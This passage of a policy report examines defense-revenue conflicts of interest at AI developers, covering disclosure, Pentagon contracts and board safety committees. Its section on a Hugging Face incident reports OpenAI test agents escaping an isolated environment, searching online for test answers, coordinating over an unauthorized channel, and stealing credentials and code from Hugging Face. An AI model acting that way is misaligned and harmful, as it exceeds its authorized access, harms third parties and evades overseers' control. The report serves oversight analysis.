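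A company must disclose the share of its revenue that comes from a customer above the threshold, but not necessarily the customer's name. Securities rules required the name, under some conditions, until the Securities and Exchange Commission loosened them in 2020, although Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a guide for investors, stated that they still do. A company must now describe its dependence on particular customers, including governments, if the information is material, meaning important to investors. The accounting standard has never required the name. According to a Chinese-language article by 程 (2026), *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that two customers each provided 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, but identified neither. Some investors guessed that they were the coding products Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

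As Anthropic's revenue has grown, so has the amount a customer can pay it without being disclosed. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer accounted for more than 10% of that, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended filing. The federal government could therefore have paid Anthropic almost $3.3 billion in those nine months, more than 16 times the ceiling of the 2025 agreement, without triggering the disclosure rule. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its threshold was about $35 billion.

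In the prospectus, Anthropic discusses the government mainly as a source of risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing. Sacra's profile contains no figure for government or defense revenue, but it does include Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue. That share is probably harder to measure than sales to armed forces, so Anthropic could add up those sales too.

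Investors and safety researchers need different information. Losing a contract worth 0.6% of revenue can't do shareholders much harm, so an accountant may reasonably leave it out. But a small contract can still influence a risk assessment if larger deals might follow, and the 10% rule doesn't account for that.

Anthropic revealed more about its defense income in court than investors would have learned from the 10% rule. To show that the Pentagon's blacklisting was harming it, the company told a judge that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue might be at risk from Defense Department work alone, The Standard reported. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, added that annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales*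 (2026), which also summarizes the court papers. The public has these figures only because Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, and a developer on good terms with the Pentagon would have no reason to file them.

### The Intercept's lawsuit

The most detailed evidence came from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Intercept sued the Pentagon with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and in September 2026 it reported on the more than 400 heavily redacted pages it had obtained. The documents revealed the risk-forecasting clause and the exchange of briefings, neither of which the Pentagon had mentioned in its announcement.

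Later versions of the agreements list additional Pentagon purchases, but officials blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. They also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment. The Intercept noted that none of the Google or xAI documents released so far has a similar section. This does not prove that those companies agreed to less oversight, because the outlet was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

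The most disputed passage concerns refusals. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and risk assessments rely on these refusals as one safeguard. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document, dated February 6, agreeing to a version with that number.

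OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company rejected the phrase when the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft and never agreed to it. But The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts and explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the released documents was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

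Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said that no current contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026). Because his statement covers only current contracts, it would be true even if the parties had signed the clause on February 6 and replaced it later that month, but Evans's statement would then be false.

Readers of the papers and the replies can be confident that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the department. They can also see that OpenAI signed something on February 6, but they can't tell which text it signed, what the oversight section requires, or how much the Pentagon has paid. The papers also don't establish whether anyone passed the request to OpenAI's safety staff, or whether those staff tested a military version separately from the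 public one. These last two gaps matter most for a study of defense-revenue bias.

The lawsuit revealed far more than any company had volunteered, but it is a poor substitute for regular disclosure. The documents became public 14 months after the Pentagon announced the agreements, and by then all four developers had released new models. Freedom-of-information law also covers only records that a federal agency holds, so it does not cover a developer's internal emails about which tests to run.

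### A disclosure rule for developers

A better rule would put the information where readers of a risk assessment would see it. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, a document that describes the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they chose. A rule could require every system card to include a conflict statement covering:

- Value: the amount the developer received from military and intelligence customers in the past year, the ceilings of its current contracts, and any sales that went through a cloud provider or defense contractor.
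- Purpose: the kind of work, such as logistics, intelligence analysis, planning or weapons, and whether the customer gets a version of the model with different safeguards.
- Duration: when each contract began and ends, and whether a renewal decision or a new bid is pending.
- Staff: how many of the people who chose, designed, ran or scored the tests also worked on a military contract, helped to sell one, or had recently served with the customer.
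- Effect on the assessment: which tests of military uplift the developer considered, which of them it ran, and who decided to drop the others.

For the hypothetical developer in the first section, the statement might explain that the company is bidding for a two-year contract worth up to $200 million to supply models for military planning, that two of its eleven evaluators have advised the bid team, and that management considered a trial of planning attacks with the model but did not run it. Readers would learn that the trial had been considered, which they could never learn from the company's framework, but they would still not know whether management dropped it because of the bid.

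No frontier developer appears to publish a statement like this. Developers would probably resist the line about dropped tests most, because they reject many tests for ordinary reasons such as cost. A developer could keep that line manageable by including only tests that its safety staff had proposed in writing. Staff might then avoid writing proposals down, so an outside evaluator would sometimes need to interview them.

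### Classification and trade secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some contracts secret, since an adversary that learned which command uses a model, and for what, could try to deceive the model or attack the network it runs on. But a conflict-of-interest statement needs much less detail. The Pentagon has already published the ceilings and general purposes of the 2025 agreements. A developer with classified work could give its total military revenue as a range, such as $100 million to $250 million, and name only broad categories of work. If the category is also classified, the developer could say that it has withheld an item, as Anthropic already promises to do for redactions in its Risk Reports.

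Companies will object that the figures would help competitors. This is a serious concern for pending bids, because a rival could learn who is competing and at what price. The developer could state only that it has a military bid pending above a certain size, then publish details such as the price and the customer's name after the award. The objection is weaker in other cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their awards as achievements, and a rival gains little from learning how many of a company's evaluators worked on a contract.

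Voluntary publication would also weaken the government's grounds for withholding contract terms. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, an agency may withhold commercial information that a company customarily and actually keeps private. Officials can't easily call a term confidential business information once the developer has published it. But many defense agreements require the government's consent before a contractor publishes anything about the work, so a developer would have to negotiate the right to disclose before signing.

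Some information will remain too sensitive for any public document. Congressional committees, the Defense Department's inspector general or an outside evaluator with security clearances could read the full contract alongside the full risk assessment, then publicly confirm that the developer's statement was accurate. This would require a legal duty to show them the material. Toh and Ayoub found that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems often fail to reach Congress, so a clearance evidently doesn't guarantee access. The public would also learn nothing from the review unless the overseers reported their findings publicly.

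### When disclosure makes advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest makes advisers more careful and their audience more skeptical, as people often assume. Participants acting as estimators judged the value of the coins in a series of jars, seeing each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other participants, the advisers, could examine each jar closely and gave the estimators a suggested value.

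The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only half of them worked with estimators who knew this.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
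| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing $6.02 below it on average, compared with $3.35 for those who did not know. But this additional $2.67 discount did not offset the $4.00 of added exaggeration. On average, advisers made more money with disclosure and estimators made less.

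Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the audience to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, because the audience has been warned. An AI developer could react in the same ways. After declaring a military contract in its system card, it might feel freer to interpret a borderline result in the more convenient way.

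Discounting for bias could be harder with AI risk assessments than with jars of coins. An estimator could subtract a few dollars from a suggested value, but a reader who learns that a developer has a $200 million contract, and then reads that its model gives "limited" help with military planning, has no obvious way to adjust that conclusion. In a 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, the same three researchers found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. For AI, this would mean printing an external evaluator's result next to the developer's own.

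The coin experiment was a short game for small stakes, and participants had no reputation to protect after it ended. A developer publishes system cards repeatedly for readers who include rivals, journalists and specialists, some of whom will test the model themselves after release. Exaggerating is riskier if one of those readers can expose it. This deterrent is stronger for cybersecurity, where outsiders can run many of the same tests, than for military uplift, where few of them have the necessary data or expertise.

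### When advisers can avoid the conflict

Sunita Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) reports three experiments with real money. Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, some of these advisers could turn down an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they advised. They were more likely to do so when they had to disclose conflicts. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, because advisers without a conflict could tell people so. Sah and Loewenstein proposed that people dislike being seen as biased and will give up some money to prevent it.

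A frontier developer can, as a company, avoid the conflict. No law forces it to sell to armed forces, and Anthropic gave up Pentagon business over contract terms, although at great loss to itself. But disclosure would probably not push many developers to do the same. It works only if developers are embarrassed by their contracts, and the companies publicized their awards. All four of the best-known developers signed agreements in the same summer, so none of them looked unusual. Many customers and officials also regard military work as a patriotic duty, so a developer might gain more favor than it loses by disclosing it.

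Once the company has signed, its evaluators are more like the advisers in the coin experiment. They can't cancel the contract, and their salaries come from the same employer whatever they report. If the company disclosed only that it has military customers, its evaluators would be in the same position as the advisers for whom Cain and colleagues found that disclosure backfired.

The staffing line of the conflict statement is more promising. A developer can't easily avoid all military revenue, but it can choose evaluators who have never worked on a military contract and keep the bid team away from them. If it must publish the number of evaluators with such ties, it has a reason to reduce that number to zero, and it can do so easily. Similarly, a manager who knows that the system card will list a canceled trial of military uplift may choose to run the trial rather than explain why the company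 didn't. A rule that requires disclosure of such choices resembles Sah and Loewenstein's experiments more closely than one that covers only revenue.

### Making the bias measurable

Disclosure can also help researchers detect bias, even if it doesn't change anyone's behavior. Baghai and Becker found that Indian rating agencies favored paying clients, a finding that was possible only because a regulator had made the agencies publish those payments. Researchers have no comparable data on AI developers. With several years of conflict statements, they could check whether a company tested for military uplift less often after winning a contract, or changed its thresholds shortly before a renewal. They could also compare the company's findings with those of external evaluators who had tested the same model.

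Any such study would be small, because few developers build frontier models, and a single suspicious pattern would not prove bias. But researchers could at least use conflict statements to see when each developer had money at stake and which of its tests to examine first.

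## Can a board safety committee overrule management?

Even if a developer declares its defense contracts in a system card, the executives who signed those contracts still decide whether to release the model. A board of directors can overrule them. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and it can form a safety committee of its own members with the power to delay a release.

An internal safety team is in a weaker position than a board committee because the executives it advises control its budget and its members' jobs, while a chief executive can't so easily remove a troublesome director. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In October OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni.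 In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the company's oversight bodies that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny being the source of a press leak. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings showed the risks of self-policing.

Directors also have a stronger claim to information. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. A committee can hire its own lawyers and technical experts if the board gives it the authority and the money. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives the audit committee of a listed company the right to hire independent advisers at the company's expense, and requires it to set up a channel for employees' confidential complaints about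 accounting. No US law appears to give safety committees the same rights, so their powers depend on what each company agrees to.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the most developed board safety committee at a frontier developer. Fortune (2024) reported that the board formed it in May 2024, less than ten days after the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The committee was weak at first. It could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), and its members included five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it with directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who was also the chief executive.

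In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. From then on, OpenAI described the committee as an independent oversight body that, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance profit with a stated public benefit. Several terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are directly relevant to defense-revenue bias.

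The SSC belongs to the nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. A contract with the for-profit company must give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model falls below the company's risk thresholds. A developer that set its thresholds too high, perhaps to please a customer, could therefore still face a veto.

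On safety and security matters, the for-profit company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocacy groups that campaigned against the restructuring, noted that the attorneys general count everything the SSC's members do in that role as a safety and security matter.

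The SSC's chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

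Delaware's terms are similar. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be off the for-profit board within a year.

These terms give the SSC nearly binding authority, although its members are still part of the OpenAI group. Outsiders can't tell how far that authority extends. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a September review that OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right or explained what it counts as "safety and security".

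### A general on the committee

Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, joined the SSC in June 2024. Until February of that year, he had run both the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks.

The case for appointing Nakasone is that few people know more about what states can do with offensive cyber tools. He would recognize when a test result shows a capability that a military unit would value, which a professor or a software executive might miss. He would also know which questions to ask about a Pentagon contract.

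The case against Nakasone's appointment is that he spent his career in the institutions that are now OpenAI's customers. A former commander may believe that a model that helps the US military makes the world safer, and so may not see military uplift as a risk. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance programs, called the appointment a betrayal of the public. Nothing on the public record shows that Nakasone has softened a safety decision. But the conflict rules that companies usually apply to directors cover financial ties, so they would miss a sympathy formed over decades of service.

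Another member, D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. The coalition found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. It also found that all of them except Kolter served on both boards.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC a few days later. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen someone with that view. Christiano also worked for the US government as head of safety at its AI Safety Institute, although that job was to test models rather than use them in the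 field.

### Two delays

The best evidence that the committee has changed a decision comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. The committee's requests for more data before a final review had also delayed other models, and management had not resisted, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

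This is more than any other frontier developer's board has shown in public. It also partly answers a criticism that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported when the restructuring went through. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. His description would fit either a week's wait for a missing test report or a confrontation over a dangerous capability. The lack of resistance is also ambiguous, because management might respect the committee or might never have faced an expensive request.

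The same trial produced an allegation about what can happen when a board depends on the chief executive for information. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, testified that if this happened, no board could accept it, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

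### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models, running as many separate agents, searched online for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorized. Around 700 of them joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code.

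The decisions that OpenAI's staff made beforehand matter most for the SSC. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests within days, but its leaders on the case did not understand what the earlier team had seen. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected its own models to it on July 20.

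None of these was a decision to release a model. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a veto over releases would have made no difference. The SSC must oversee safety during model development as well as deployment, and its approval right might allow it to stop a test. But that depends on the unpublished contract, and on somebody telling the committee that the test was going wrong. The warning signs did not reach even the people leading the response on July 5, and part-time directors probably had less access to the facts than they did.

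In its first disclosure after the incident, OpenAI (2026) stated that the SSC was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new security controls and their effects. The company also paused some training and delayed its largest planned training run, but it has not said whether the committee asked for this. In its August account, which does not mention the SSC, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For example, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

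Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. One coalition member, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon contracts, so the review comes from committed critics. Still, OpenAI could easily refute the point by naming the staff. Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial did not help the company's case, since Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

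### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. A year earlier, his office had signed the memorandum on the SSC's powers. The defendants include the for-profit company and the OpenAI Foundation; the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew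 Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

No court has ruled on the allegations, and the case rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum. If the central claim is true, the company repeatedly continued unsafe tests while a committee had authority over safety, and the directors either did not know or did not stop it. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's directors have better access than an outside investigator, but they too rely on its employees to find and report the relevant facts.

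### What other developers have

At Google DeepMind, internal councils of executives and senior staff review safety evidence. Its parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to create a board committee on risk and compliance, but only to settle a shareholder lawsuit about antitrust. A Microsoft board committee reviews the company's policies on responsible AI, along with environmental and social issues. Under the company's 2025 framework for frontier models, executives or their delegates decide on deployment.

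Microsoft's management also bypassed a safety body, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI staffed jointly to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed it. The company denied this to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it.

Meta's 2025 framework leaves release decisions to senior management. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so any director who overruled him could soon lose their seat. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy settlement with the company required an independent privacy committee on the board and limited Zuckerberg's power to remove its members, but nothing comparable covers AI safety. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, planned in its 2025 framework to make individual employees responsible for particular risks. None of these four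 developers appears to have published a rule giving a board committee the right to stop a model.

### Evidence from banks

Banks provide the best data on whether strong risk oversight goes with better results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. The score covered, among other things, whether the chief risk officer was one of the bank's five best-paid executives, the banking experience of the independent members of the board's risk committee, and how often that committee met.

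Banks that scored higher in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008, were less exposed to extreme losses, and earned better returns. Over the full 16 years, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

An alternative explanation is that cautious banks both hire powerful risk officers and avoid reckless loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences in culture. That comparison can't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive made a bank more careful and strengthened its risk department in the same year. The score also combines the risk officer with the committee, so the study can't isolate the committee's effect. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee in 2022 but went without a chief risk officer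 for about eight months of that year, and it failed in March 2023.

Bank directors also have a financial reason to listen to a risk committee, because bad loans eventually cost the bank money. If an AI developer understates military uplift, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and the developer may keep the revenue. The same kind of committee may therefore accomplish less at an AI developer than the study's findings suggest.

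### Blue Bell and Boeing

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, who allegedly had no system for overseeing safety. In 2015, an outbreak of the bacterium listeria at the company had killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

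The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Yet according to the complaint, no board committee dealt with it, the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and managers had no standing instructions to report problems. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes did not show that directors heard about them. The directors later settled for $60 million.

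The Boeing case followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let shareholders sue the directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety and that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks. They also alleged that, after the first crash, directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

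Both rulings came at an early stage, when the court assumes that the complaint's allegations are true. No judge found that a safety committee would have saved anyone, and many companies without one never have a disaster. Having a committee does not guarantee safety either. Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety in August 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts, though nobody died.

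The legal standard is also undemanding. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings, but their effort doesn't have to succeed. The doctrine works best where a company has broken the law, and Delaware's judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. No law requires an AI developer to measure how much its model would help an army plan an attack.

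California's AI safety law, SB 53, narrows that gap slightly. It fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow their own published frontier AI frameworks. Directors who never checked whether the company was following its framework might face a claim like the one against Blue Bell's board. But a developer that leaves conventional weapons out of its framework does not violate the framework by failing to test for them.

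### A committee faces a Pentagon contract

Directors of a typical developer owe their duties to the company that earns the defense revenue. The SSC's members owe theirs to a nonprofit and its mission, which is better, but the nonprofit has a stake worth close to $200 billion in the business. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon is worth at most a thousandth of that, but a quarrel with Washington that took 5% off the company's value would cost the nonprofit about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it planned to spend in the year after March 2026. The rule about considering only the mission requires directors to ignore that loss, but nobody can check whether they do.

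The mission is also flexible. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that OpenAI's directors can present a Pentagon contract as an investment that pays for both AI development and charity. Courts generally defer to such judgments. A director could sincerely believe that arming a democracy serves humanity and approve the contract without thinking about shareholders.

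Secrecy adds a practical obstacle. Federal rules require the most senior officials of a contractor that handles classified information to have security clearances, but the board can formally exclude other directors from classified material instead of having them cleared. An excluded director can't read the classified parts of a contract or the results of tests on secret tasks. The clearance status of SSC members is not public. The member who used to head the NSA would be likely to have a clearance, so the person with the closest ties to the customer might be the only one able to check the work done for it.

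The committee may also never see the relevant decision. Its chair is entitled to the information that the for-profit company's board receives, but this helps only if management gives that board the right material. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter described the committee's scope as "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would refuse fewer military requests, and building one would surely fall within that scope. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon's request or any other part of the agreement between them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose this.

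Independent advisers would help with several of these problems. The committee could hire a weapons expert with a clearance and no ties to the developer or the Pentagon to read the classified material and report a conclusion that uncleared directors could use. The adviser would need a contract with the committee itself and a budget that executives could not cut. Such experts would be hard to find because most experts with clearances work for the government or its contractors.

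If staff could report directly to the committee, directors would learn facts that executives had left out. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board, instead of to the chief executive, had better stock returns during the financial crisis. The same doubt about cautious banks applies here. At an AI developer, the head of safety evaluation could meet the committee regularly without executives present, and management would need the committee's consent to fire that person or cut the team. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the SSC only after they had lost their jobs. Outside assessors can also report to directors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that evaluators working inside a developer take serious or unresolved concerns to its board or to a body such as the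 SSC.

The committee also needs a written duty to look for conflicts over defense work, since advisers and whistleblowers can't help directors who never ask about that work. Its charter could require management to report every military bid above a set value before submitting it, and to report any test of military uplift that safety staff proposed and management rejected. Any version of a model with weaker safeguards for a military customer would need the committee's approval. Members with recent ties to that customer could answer questions but would not vote.

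At the hypothetical developer bidding for $200 million of military planning work, a committee that reviewed only releases would never hear about the canceled trial. Under a written duty, the committee would learn of the bid and the cancellation together, and its directors could order the trial to go ahead. They might still side with management, but they would have to record their reasons in the minutes, which shareholders can demand to see in a lawsuit. Blue Bell's directors got into trouble partly because their minutes showed so little discussion of food safety.

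## Do public-benefit status and trusts protect safety judgments from a military customer?

Directors on a safety committee still owe the same duties as the rest of the board, and at most companies those duties favor shareholders, who gain from defense sales. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must weigh a public benefit alongside profit. A separate body also chooses directors at each company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's.

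### What Delaware law asks of a PBC's directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may spend money on safety if they can connect it with the company's long-term value, but they run into legal trouble when they put another goal ahead of shareholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

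Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A board's decision satisfies the law if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

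The duty of a PBC's directors permits spending on safety much more than it requires it. If the hypothetical developer with a $200 million bid pending were a PBC, its directors could pay for the trial of military uplift even at the risk of losing the contract, and a shareholder who sued them would probably lose. But they could also cancel the trial on the reasoning that a stronger army benefits the public, and a suit over that decision would probably fail too.

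Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares out of roughly 17 billion, so any pension fund could qualify. A civilian whose home an army destroyed using a PBC's model could not sue under this provision, because under the statute directors owe no duty to such people on account of the public benefit. The company can also shield its directors from paying damages if they strike the balance badly.

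A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but state law doesn't require it to use an outside standard or auditor. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the shares, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough once the board proposes the change, unless the company's charter requires more. Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Outsiders cannot rely much on a safeguard that a company can drop without telling anyone. xAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon about 14 months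 after the change, though nothing on the public record connects the two events.

### Who controls Anthropic after the stock offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

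The public can buy only one of the five classes of stock that Anthropic described in its October prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
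| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers most questions that shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. The founders win any general vote on which they agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if a majority of them can't agree, their special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders keep control even if they give away nearly all their other stock, and issuing new shares doesn't dilute that control.

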